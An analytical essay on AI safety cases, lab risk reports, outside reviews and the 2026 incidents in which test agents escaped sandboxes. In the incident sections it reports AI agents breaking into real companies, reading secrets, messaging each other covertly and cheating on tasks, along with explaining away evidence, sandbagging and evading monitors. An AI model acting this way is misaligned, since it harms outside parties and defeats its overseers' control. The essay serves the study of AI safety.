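Experimenters can write down the assumptions behind their tests too, in ordinary prose. Engineers call the result a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases are the closest thing frontier labs have to a substitute for proof, and the labs borrowed the idea from older industries.

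### From reactors and aircraft to AI

In Britain, a company that wants to run a nuclear reactor must give the regulator a written case that it is safe, and the regulator can refuse permission. The burden of proof is on the company, and Miles Brundage wanted OpenAI to bear the same burden when it releases a model. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers across the industry should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

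Reactors and aircraft suit this kind of argument. As Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, engineers design them to precise specifications and can search systematically for hazards, for example by working backwards from a crash to the failures that could cause it. They then divide the claim that the whole system is safe into claims about its parts, and support those with tests, design checks and sometimes formal proofs. Language models don't fit this pattern well, because developers discover what a model can do only after training it, and a supplier may change a model without notice after another business has built a product on it.

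Even in aviation, a safety case can be badly wrong. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all fourteen people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, found that the people responsible for the safety case had widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for decades, so they were arguing for a conclusion they already believed.

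### A small case for a hospital

Lee and colleagues describe three elements of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence is something like a test result, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

Suppose a hospital wants a language model to read doctors' notes and propose drug doses. It claims that the assistant will lead to an overdose, meaning a dose above the hospital's printed limit, in at most 0.003% of prescriptions, and that this is acceptable. (The figures are invented.)

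| Step | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Staff drew 10,000 old prescriptions at random, and the assistant proposed no overdoses | Experiment |
| So it proposes an overdose for at most 0.03% of such prescriptions, with 95% confidence | Deduction |
| Next year's prescriptions will resemble the old ones | Judgement |
| Pharmacists check every dose, and in a trial they missed 80 of 1,000 planted overdoses | Experiment |
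| So they miss at most 10% of such overdoses, with 95% confidence | Deduction |
| They will catch the assistant's real mistakes as often as the planted ones | Judgement |
| So at most 0.003% of prescriptions lead to an overdose | Deduction |
| That risk is acceptable, given what the hospital gains | Judgement |

The deductions are the safest part. Each of the two limits has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, so the combined figure has at least 90% confidence. At that figure, a hospital with 200,000 prescriptions a year could have up to six overdoses a year. Whether six is acceptable depends partly on how many there would be without the assistant, which the hospital may never have counted. Lee and colleagues note that developers often have to compare AI with existing people or systems that nobody formally certified.

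A critic would do better to attack the judgements. The hospital might open a children's ward, which would make next year's prescriptions different from the old ones. Pharmacists who have watched the assistant get thousands of doses right may stop checking carefully. If the supplier updates the model, the 10,000 tests will have been run on a model the hospital no longer uses. The claim also leaves out doses that are too small and prescriptions for the wrong drug, and evidence about overdoses will not reveal those omissions.

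### What 10,000 clean tests can establish

The figure of 0.03% comes from a short calculation. If a system fails on a share p of its uses, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper limit is the value of p for which that chance is 5%. For large n,

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05 gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

With 10,000 clean trials, the limit is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. If the true failure rate were any higher, a clean run would happen less than one time in twenty. For the self-driving car that covered a million miles without its driver intervening, the same rule gives a limit of three failures per million miles.

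A limit of 0.03% still allows 300,000 failures in a billion uses, which is a lot for a product with many users. The real number may be far lower, even zero, but the tests can't show that. To lower the limit to one failure in a billion, a lab would need three billion clean trials. If even one of the 10,000 trials fails, the limit rises to about 0.047%.

The rule also requires independent trials. Suppose testers write 100 scenarios and reword each one 100 times. If the model treats all the versions of a scenario alike, they have effectively run only 100 trials, and the limit is 3%.

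The more serious condition is that the tests must be a random sample of real use. Suppose 1% of real use consists of long sessions in which the model works by itself for hours, and no test covers them. The model could fail in every such session and still pass all 10,000 tests. The overall failure rate could then be just over 1%, or about ten million failures in a billion uses. The calculation would still be correct, but only for the kinds of use that were tested.

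Testers can fix this if they know what is missing. For example, they can run 10,000 trials on long sessions alone and get a separate limit of 0.03% for those. They can't do that for uses nobody has thought of. Attackers search for a prompt that works and can then share it with thousands of others, so a thousand hours of unsuccessful attacks by a red team don't count as a thousand random trials. The limit also fails if a model recognises tests and behaves better in them.

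### Four kinds of argument

In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and three colleagues sorted the arguments a developer might make that an advanced AI system is safe into four types. A developer can argue that the system is too weak to cause a catastrophe (inability), that safeguards would stop it (control), or that it would behave well even though it could do harm (trustworthiness). If people can no longer judge the system themselves, the developer might rely on the judgment of another AI that has earned their trust (deference).

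Inability is the easiest of these to support by testing, because a model that can't do a task even with testers' help is unlikely to do it by accident. But the argument stops working as models improve. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Once a developer can't rule out a dangerous ability, it has to rely on arguments about safeguards or the model's character, which are harder to test.

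### Anthropic replaces a list of controls with an argument

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, has moved steadily towards safety cases. The first version, from 2023, set required protections for each level of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic had committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Such commitments were normal at the time. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three such policies, all of which set conditions for halting development.

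In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began to require an "affirmative case" that a model was far enough from a dangerous capability. By February 2026, Anthropic (2026) found it increasingly hard to rule out that a model had crossed one threshold for automated AI research, and acknowledged that doing so took more subjective assessments than it would like. So it wrote a sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, even though it had judged that the model didn't cross the threshold.

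Later that month Anthropic rewrote the whole policy as *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, explains that fixed lists of future controls had proved "overly rigid" and that Anthropic now prefers to specify what a developer should have to argue. For example, when AI systems are powerful and trusted enough to make sabotage plausible, a developer should make a strong argument that the systems won't commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. That claim would serve well as the top claim of a safety case. Anthropic expects the argument to rest mostly on the systems' inability to commit such sabotage at first, and later to need monitoring, restrictions on the model, and evidence about its tendency to deceive.

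However, Anthropic recommends this standard to the industry and expects to meet it, but doesn't promise to. Its reason is that if one careful developer stops while others go on, the least careful ones set the pace. Anthropic commits to delay only in certain cases, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It remains free to delay at other times and has done so. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment.

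Under the same policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. If their decision relies heavily on the argument that competitors pose similar risks anyway, the board and an independent trust must also approve the report. Unlike a reactor operator, who needs a regulator's permission, Anthropic normally gives itself permission. It seems to recognize this weakness, since it writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which arguments are good enough.

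### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* comes closest to a full safety case. Its section on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues harmful aims of its own, builds the argument from eight numbered claims, including versions of the first three types in Clymer's list.

Anthropic makes an inability argument, claiming that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities they could use covertly. It also claims that they are very unlikely to be severely misaligned across the board without its knowledge, based on its experience of earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models to behave badly, a review of how it trained the current models, and an alignment assessment. It argues that monitoring, code review and restricted environments would probably limit the damage from the kinds of misalignment it considers more likely, and that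 its list of dangers is complete enough. Anthropic also includes a review by Claude, which is a small step towards deference.

Most of the evidence is experimental, but people must use judgement to get from it to the conclusion. An experiment can show that one harmful training process left traces the auditors could find. Someone still has to judge whether an accidental fault in Claude's real training would leave similar traces. Anthropic acknowledges this kind of doubt in its own list of limitations. It warns that models may have stronger covert abilities than it believes, their abilities or tendencies may change suddenly with scale, they may recognise tests more often than it thinks, and misalignment that appears only in certain contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

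Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" in February to "low" in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Axios quoted Anthropic as saying it was less confident about an unreleased system, Model 2, because its most concrete capability tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". A lab can't base an inability argument on a test that every new model passes.

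The contractor chats in that headline show a different weakness. For eleven months, Anthropic ran chats with contractors without the filters meant to block help with biological weapons. Any argument that assumed those filters were on everywhere would have been wrong about 133 million conversations, however good the tests of the filters were. The welded relay in the gate was the same kind of gap. Anthropic disclosed the lapse, and its policy requires it to report noteworthy departures from the protections it has described.

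### Which of these are safety cases?

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published similar rules and proposals. OpenAI (2026) still treats its Preparedness Framework, which ties safeguards to levels of dangerous capability, as the foundation of its risk management. In May it added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices meet new laws in California and the European Union. This framework covers released models and, for the risk that a model might evade oversight, some models that OpenAI uses only internally. "Towards safety cases for frontier AI training", a proposal OpenAI published in September 2026, adopts the term "safety case" from older industries. Its focus on training matters because a model that can use tools may do harm before anyone decides to release it.

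The September 2025 version of DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a "safety case review" before the company releases a model that has reached one of its critical capability levels. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, DeepMind extended the requirement to large-scale internal use.

| Document | What it contains | Is it a safety case? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's August 2026 report, misalignment section | Numbered claims, evidence, limitations and a conclusion | Nearly; no outside body has to accept it |
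| The same report, sections on automated research and on weapons | Evidence and a risk rating, in a less formal argument | It resembles one |
| Anthropic's scaling policy | The conclusions a developer should be able to defend | No, it sets a standard for them |
| OpenAI's governance framework | How OpenAI assesses and reduces risks | No, it describes a process |
| OpenAI's September 2026 proposal | A plan to apply safety cases to training | No, it is a proposal |
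| DeepMind's framework | Capability levels and a duty to review | No, but it requires them |

The risk reports also differ from a reactor's safety case in timing. Each covers models already in use on a given date, although Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. Mathur reports that Dario Amodei now wants a law requiring companies to assess risks before they start training a new frontier model or using it internally. Regulators could then block training or release if they found the risk unacceptable, which would make an AI company's position much more like a reactor operator's.

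### What outside reviewers can check

METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, has reviewed Anthropic's arguments since 2025. In that year's pilot report, Anthropic judged the risk of harmful autonomous action by Claude Opus 4 to be very low but "not completely negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was based on both a redacted and an unredacted draft of that report. The following March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6, found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places.

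METR was harsher about part of the February 2026 Risk Report, in which Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (METR, 2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. When METR published its verdict in May, it expected Anthropic to revise the text, so it released both an original and an updated review. An advantage of a written argument is that a reviewer can reject the reasoning without having to prove that the model is dangerous.

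Reviewers have had very different amounts of access. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called relatively lightweight, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing, and METR's reviewers did not change their conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi described METR as criticizing the risk report's methodology but agreeing that the risk was low.

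METR got much more for the section on automated research. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes eleven weeks with internal test scores, training information and interviews with staff. The question was whether Anthropic's models had passed a warning line. Under the July version of the policy, that happens if AI progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling the speed means fitting two years of progress into one, so if a normal year makes AI training nine times as effective, a year at double speed makes it 81 times as effective.

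Anthropic believed that its models had not reached the early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR's best estimate for October was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. Because that range includes values below and above two, METR couldn't settle whether the threshold had been crossed, even with eleven weeks of privileged access. The threshold is also hard to specify, and Anthropic has revised its wording more than once.

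Outsiders can't fully check METR's work either. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most convincing. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. His concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement as well as Anthropic's.

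### Compared with a guarantee

Guaranteed safe AI requires a number, stated assumptions, and a result that outsiders can check. Of these three, the labs' documents do best at stating assumptions. Critics can use Anthropic's limitations section to see where to start, and its scaling policy requires the company to describe the dangers it considered and the protections it relied on.

They are worse at quantifying the risk. Readers can interpret a headline rating of "low" in many ways, and verbal estimates are hard to combine. Suppose one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1% and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" to mean that safeguards work 70% of the time. Multiplying the 1% by the 30% chance that safeguards fail gives a 0.3% chance of harm. Another reader, who takes the same phrases to mean 5% and 55%, gets 2.25%, more than seven times as much. But a precise figure without good evidence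 would be worse than the words, because people would trust it more.

Proofs and risk reports differ most in how easily outsiders can check them. Anyone can rerun a proof checker, but checking a risk report requires the underlying data, enough expertise to judge it and permission to publish the findings. Outsiders would need much the same data and expertise, though, to examine the world model a proof relies on.

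The labs' best reply is that an explicit argument with acknowledged gaps is better than a proof about the wrong model. Zac Hatfield-Dodds came close to saying so when he recommended listing the dangers directly instead of building a world model. Anthropic gave up fixed lists of controls for a similar reason. It doesn't yet know enough to say in advance which tests or protections a future system will need. A developer in that position would have to guess what to put in a formal specification, and any guarantee proved from it would depend on that guess.

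The reply is persuasive for questions such as whether Claude has hidden aims, where nobody has a world model good enough to make a proof worthwhile. It is much weaker for a motor controller or a DNA screening system. An argument in prose can also have gaps that its writers never notice, as the Nimrod safety case did, and no program checks that each step follows. Admitting gaps makes people safer only if someone is required to act on them. Under Anthropic's policy, a reviewer can publish a damning assessment, but the company's own officers still decide whether to go ahead.

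### A proof as one piece of evidence

A developer can use a proof as evidence in a safety case. Lee and colleagues list formal methods as one of seven families of evidence for AI safety cases, alongside experiments, expert opinion and records of real use.

In the hospital, engineers could put a small program between the assistant and the drug pump to block any dose above the printed limit. They could prove that no higher dose gets through, whatever the language model proposes. The argument about overdoses would then no longer depend on the 10,000 clean tests, the assumption that next year's prescriptions resemble the old ones, or the alertness of the pharmacists.

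It would need new assumptions, which people would have to check by other means: that the printed limits are right, that someone has entered the patient's weight correctly, and that every dose goes through the program. The tests would still be useful, because a dose below the limit can be wrong for a particular patient.

Similar evidence would fit in parts of Anthropic's August report. Some of its argument relies on sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep a model away from outside systems. Engineers could try to prove that a sandbox's software allows connections only to an approved list of addresses. They would still have to make sure that staff set up the sandbox as the proof assumes, which did not always happen in 2026. Such a proof would strengthen the claim that Anthropic can contain the damage if a model misbehaves, but it would not support the claim that severe hidden misalignment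 is very unlikely. For that, Anthropic has only experiments and its staff's judgement of what they mean.

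## Where does learning by experiment stop working?

Whether that judgement deserves trust depends on how long the labs can keep learning from experiments as models get stronger. Learning by experiment requires failures to be visible, survivable and informative about the next model. A fault like flattery meets all three conditions, because testers can see it, nobody suffers lasting harm while they study it, and a fix for this model will probably help with the next. Critics argue that very capable AI will break every one of these conditions, and events in 2026 partly tested that argument.

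### Tests that broke into real companies

Labs run cybersecurity evaluations to learn how dangerous a model has become. They ask it to break into a practice target, often with its safeguards reduced, and rely on a sandbox to keep it away from real systems.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their sandbox during such a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems.

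OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives several causes for the incident. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and agents that were stuck rarely gave up. Many looked for answers online. Training had rewarded similar cheating, which may have made this more likely. OpenAI had set the agents to work separately, but they found a way to exchange messages. Some adopted aims that other agents proposed, while a few refused to take part.

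Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The prompts said that Claude had no internet access, but a testing partner's environment had an open connection. In the case that later worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. By the time of the disclosure, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. A fourth incident, from January, became known only in August.

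Both companies stopped some of their work. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and on 26 August its largest planned training run was still on hold. According to OpenAI, a significant number of other jobs involving its Astra models also stayed paused until they could meet stricter security rules. Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity testing of unreleased models and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). By the end of August it had resumed the outside testing and most of the training.

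### Failures that nobody sees

A model that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run.

To see how much this could distort a result, suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, but otherwise misbehaves in 10% of cases. If it recognises 2% of tests, testers will measure a rate of 9.8%. If it recognises 20.6%, they will measure 7.9%, which is still a clear warning. At 99%, they will measure 0.1%, and the model will look safe. On these assumptions, the main concern about the reported rise is that it may continue, rather than its effect on today's scores.

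The calculation also assumes that every test is equally easy for the model to recognise. A scenario that offers the model a chance to seize power is probably easier to recognise as a test than an ordinary programming job, so the worst behaviour may be the first that testers can no longer observe.

Labs can also monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is harder to monitor this way than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no evidence of messages hidden in innocent-looking text. It stresses that most of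 these findings come from tests in which it had asked the model to evade its monitors.

Astra otherwise seemed better behaved than Sol. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. That may well be a real improvement, but if the monitors rely partly on the model's written reasoning, and that reasoning has become less revealing, some of the drop could be misbehaviour the monitors missed. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

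Some outside experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying and extending its "looped" design until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all (Fortune, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable.

In the July failures at OpenAI, by contrast, the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. OpenAI says its current monitoring of chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but no such monitoring was running on those tests. One internal team had seen some of the unauthorised messages and internet access in late May. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know about the message board or understand its importance. Money and better procedures can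 fix such gaps in oversight, and OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all training and testing in which its strongest models use tools.

Anthropic reported less reassuring results in September. When it ran one of its existing monitors over the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, though newer monitors that can block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably.

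Researchers who study evaluation awareness usually worry that a model will recognise a test and behave better than it would in real life. In this incident, Mythos 5 was connected to the real internet but kept writing that it was in a simulation, and it behaved worse. Anthropic later built a simulated version of the situation, in which Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. In each of those runs, it had described at least part of the situation as fake. Because the situation was in fact simulated this time, Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to real systems.

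Some evidence is available only after a model is released. In its March review of Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) wrote that it was more confident the risk was very low because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. METR's use of that evidence was reasonable, but Anthropic could not have had it when deciding whether to release the model.

### Failures that allow no second attempt

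Google DeepMind's safety researchers already accept that ordinary trial and error is unsafe for the gravest risks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, draws a much bleaker conclusion. He set out the argument in a 2022 essay, *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, and returned to it in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026). (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.)

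People can learn only from experiments that do not kill everyone when they go wrong, so they have to experiment on AI too weak to do that and then apply the lessons to AI that is strong enough. The difference in strength itself matters, because a system that reasons well will know whether it could win if it turned on people. Yudkowsky compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion.

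He takes his main examples from space travel. Before NASA launched the Mars Observer in 1992, its engineers had flown earlier probes, could test parts in a vacuum chamber and knew the relevant physics very well. They lost contact with the probe three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The most likely cause was a slow leak of fuel vapours during eleven months of weightlessness, which nobody had reproduced on Earth.

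A mistake can also disable the means of correcting it, as happened with the Viking 1 lander. Its designers had planned for mistakes by allowing engineers to update its software by radio. In 1982 an update meant to protect the battery overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and nobody could send another. Monitoring and shutdown could fail in the same way. The secrets that OpenAI's agents read included credentials for one of the company's security monitoring tools. OpenAI was still able to stop the tests, but a more capable system with hostile aims might have used such access to prevent that.

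Critics have often taken Yudkowsky to mean that experiments on weaker AI teach nothing, but he thinks people learn something from them, just not enough. In 2022, Paul Christiano accused him of conflating two claims, that people must get alignment right on the first critical attempt and that they can learn nothing useful beforehand. Several commenters on the new essay thought that it cleared this up but did not resolve the real disagreement.

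One of them, apparently the Anthropic researcher Sam Marks, gave the clearest version of the empiricist reply. Each new level of capability carries some chance of a catastrophe that people can't undo, and work with weaker systems can substantially reduce that chance. This work includes alignment research, making the rest of the world harder to attack, and using the weaker systems for useful labour. How much it helps depends on how much time people have, how well they use it, and how closely the weaker systems resemble the stronger ones.

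As an invented example, suppose there are five more steps in capability, each with a 10% risk of catastrophe. The chance of getting through all five is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59%. If the lessons from each step halve the risk at the next, the chance rises to 82%. But suppose the last step is the first at which AI could overpower people, and the earlier lessons hardly apply there. If the risk at that step is 50%, the overall chance falls to 41%, even if the risk halves at each step until then.

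The two sides therefore disagree about how much carries over to that last step, and nobody has measured it. Another commenter argued that forecasters can usually learn something from similar cases, so anyone who claims that one future step will be unlike all the earlier ones needs to argue for it. Yudkowsky's argument is that a system with the power to win has a reason to act differently. But this applies only to a system whose aims conflict with people's, and the two sides also disagree about whether experiments on weaker models can prevent such aims.

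The 2026 incidents can't settle this. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond their assigned tasks, and the models never tried to hide the evidence. The incidents were survivable because the systems had limited goals and capabilities, not because anyone had planned for a safe failure.

Yudkowsky writes that mathematics can't prove an AI safe, even in principle, and that statistical guarantees no longer hold once real conditions differ from test conditions. He concludes that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like today's methods.

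### Lessons that go out of date

DeepMind's case for learning from weaker models assumes that capabilities grow smoothly. The best recent evidence on this assumption concerns Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company's scores on a broad index of AI tests had been rising since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives METR's 95% confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8 and adds that METR was confident faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

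This looks more like gradual acceleration than a jump, but as thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models can argue that there was a single jump when the Mythos models appeared, with no change in the rate before or after. That argument fails once the unreleased models are included. The premise of smooth growth still holds, but people need private data to see this.

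Faster progress also shortens the time a lesson stays useful. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. By then the company had changed its training so much that it chose to put more effort into studying newer models. According to The Indian Express, three more internal models finished training between July and October. At that pace, a fault that takes seven months to find may be in a model several generations old.

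Behaviour has been less predictable. Anthropic ran its simulated break-in on a series of models:

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% |

Anthropic warns against reading too much into the exact figures, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Still, nobody could have predicted the result for Mythos 5 from the two models at the top of the table.

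Part of the explanation is a decision about training. Anthropic had made two versions of Mythos 5, one with and one without some early exercises meant to teach the model to respect limits, for example by rewarding it for giving up when a task was impossible. Staff found the version without the exercises more pleasant to use. Its alignment scores were slightly worse, but within the variation Anthropic had seen between earlier runs, so the company chose it. With the tests it had, Anthropic could not distinguish an important difference from noise, and it now calls the choice a mistake.

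Anthropic had some warning from weaker models, though. Its earlier reports described milder forms of both faults it found in the incidents, recklessness and a habit of explaining away inconvenient evidence. One model had justified price-fixing in a business simulation after calling it unethical. Anthropic learned from experiments on those models what kind of failure to expect, but not how serious it would become.

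### Caught in time?

Critics can argue that the testing itself did the damage. Hugging Face and the organisations that Claude attacked had not agreed to take part in an experiment. The labs were also slow to notice. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days before an alert at OpenAI started the investigation that traced the attack to OpenAI's own agents. Anthropic looked for similar cases only after reading OpenAI's disclosure, and its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this serious.

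An empiricist would point to the experiments that followed. Anthropic deliberately trained a model in 80 environments where cheating could earn a reward, then put it in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. That model attacked in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary Claude models tested did. This is good evidence that flawed training environments can cause such behaviour, and it gives developers something specific to fix. In another experiment, the researchers gave a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 a wider range of alignment exercises. Its average score for biased reasoning was 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5.

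Anthropic had also caught some problems early. In February it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after noticing signs of reward hacking. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found faults in more than 10% of the environments in use. Even so, the newest models did serious harm in about a third of the simulated break-ins.

The labs' first explanations also needed correcting. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, relying heavily on what Claude had written about its own beliefs. By September it had run further experiments, in which stronger hints that the internet was real made little difference to what Mythos 5 did. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic withdrew its earlier explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims.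 It learned from the evidence, as an empiricist should, but the public had only the more reassuring explanation for about a month, until Anthropic acknowledged alignment failures on 31 August.

Outside investigators could have checked such accounts, but companies sometimes limited what they could examine. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, a period that covers the attack but not the warning signs in May. Anthropic has since agreed to give METR wide access to information about its own incidents, including records from outside the period of the incidents themselves.

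The record supports the empiricists' claim that labs can study and reduce a fault once they know about it, but it gives much less support to the idea that they will find the fault before it does harm.

### What a proof would have added

Proofs could have helped with some of these failures but not others.

| What went wrong | Could someone have stated the requirement precisely? | What could a proof have done? |
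|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents exploited unknown flaws in software connected to their sandbox | Yes: no data may pass between an agent and the internet | Ruled out this kind of escape, if it covered every service the agents could reach |
| Anthropic's testing partner left an internet connection open | Yes, in the same words | Little, because people had not set up the system as intended |
| Models took reckless actions and explained away evidence | No | Nothing about the conduct, though a sealed sandbox would have contained the harm |
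| OpenAI's monitors were not running, and warnings did not reach the right people | Only in part | Little |

Proofs about a sandbox have a great advantage over proofs about an AI because they don't require knowing anything about the agent's aims. The verifier can assume that the agent may send any message, just as the gate's verifier allowed for any combination of buttons. Such a proof would hold for a badly behaved model as well as for a good one. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

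A proof is useful only if the requirement it proves is the right one. OpenAI let its agents use an internal service for installing software, which itself had limited internet access. Engineers could have produced a valid proof that agents could contact only approved services, and the agents would still have reached the internet through this one. A useful proof would also have had to cover the service, which was another company's product and would probably have been laborious to verify. Trying to write the specification might have helped more, because someone would have had to ask what "no internet access" meant for each connected service.

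The open connection at Anthropic's partner came from a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic now asks its partners to confirm before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed. A program could do this check automatically, but it would be inspecting one real system, like testing the gate's relays, rather than proving a theorem about sandboxes in general.

Such proofs can't cover the model's conduct, which was a large part of the problem. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI concluded alignment had failed as much as security. Nobody can yet write a formula for "don't explain away evidence that the target is real". A sealed sandbox also protects people only while the model stays inside it, and companies build these models to work on real systems.

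The remedies the two companies described in August were stronger isolation, more monitoring and repeated attack, not proofs. OpenAI is adding barriers so that one compromised component no longer gives access to the internet, and it continuously attacks those barriers with its own models. Anthropic has moved its riskiest internal cybersecurity tests to stronger sandboxes and asks unreleased models to try to escape.

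Anthropic has taken one step familiar from formal methods. After discovering that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised a model's chain of thought, it rebuilt the software behind its training environments and now requires them to conform to an agreed specification. A natural next step would be to formally verify a sandbox, since the main requirement, containment, can be stated in one sentence. A proof of containment could serve as evidence in the safety cases that OpenAI has proposed for use during training. The labs already have models that are good at escaping sandboxes, and could have them attack the verified one to find out what the proof had left out.
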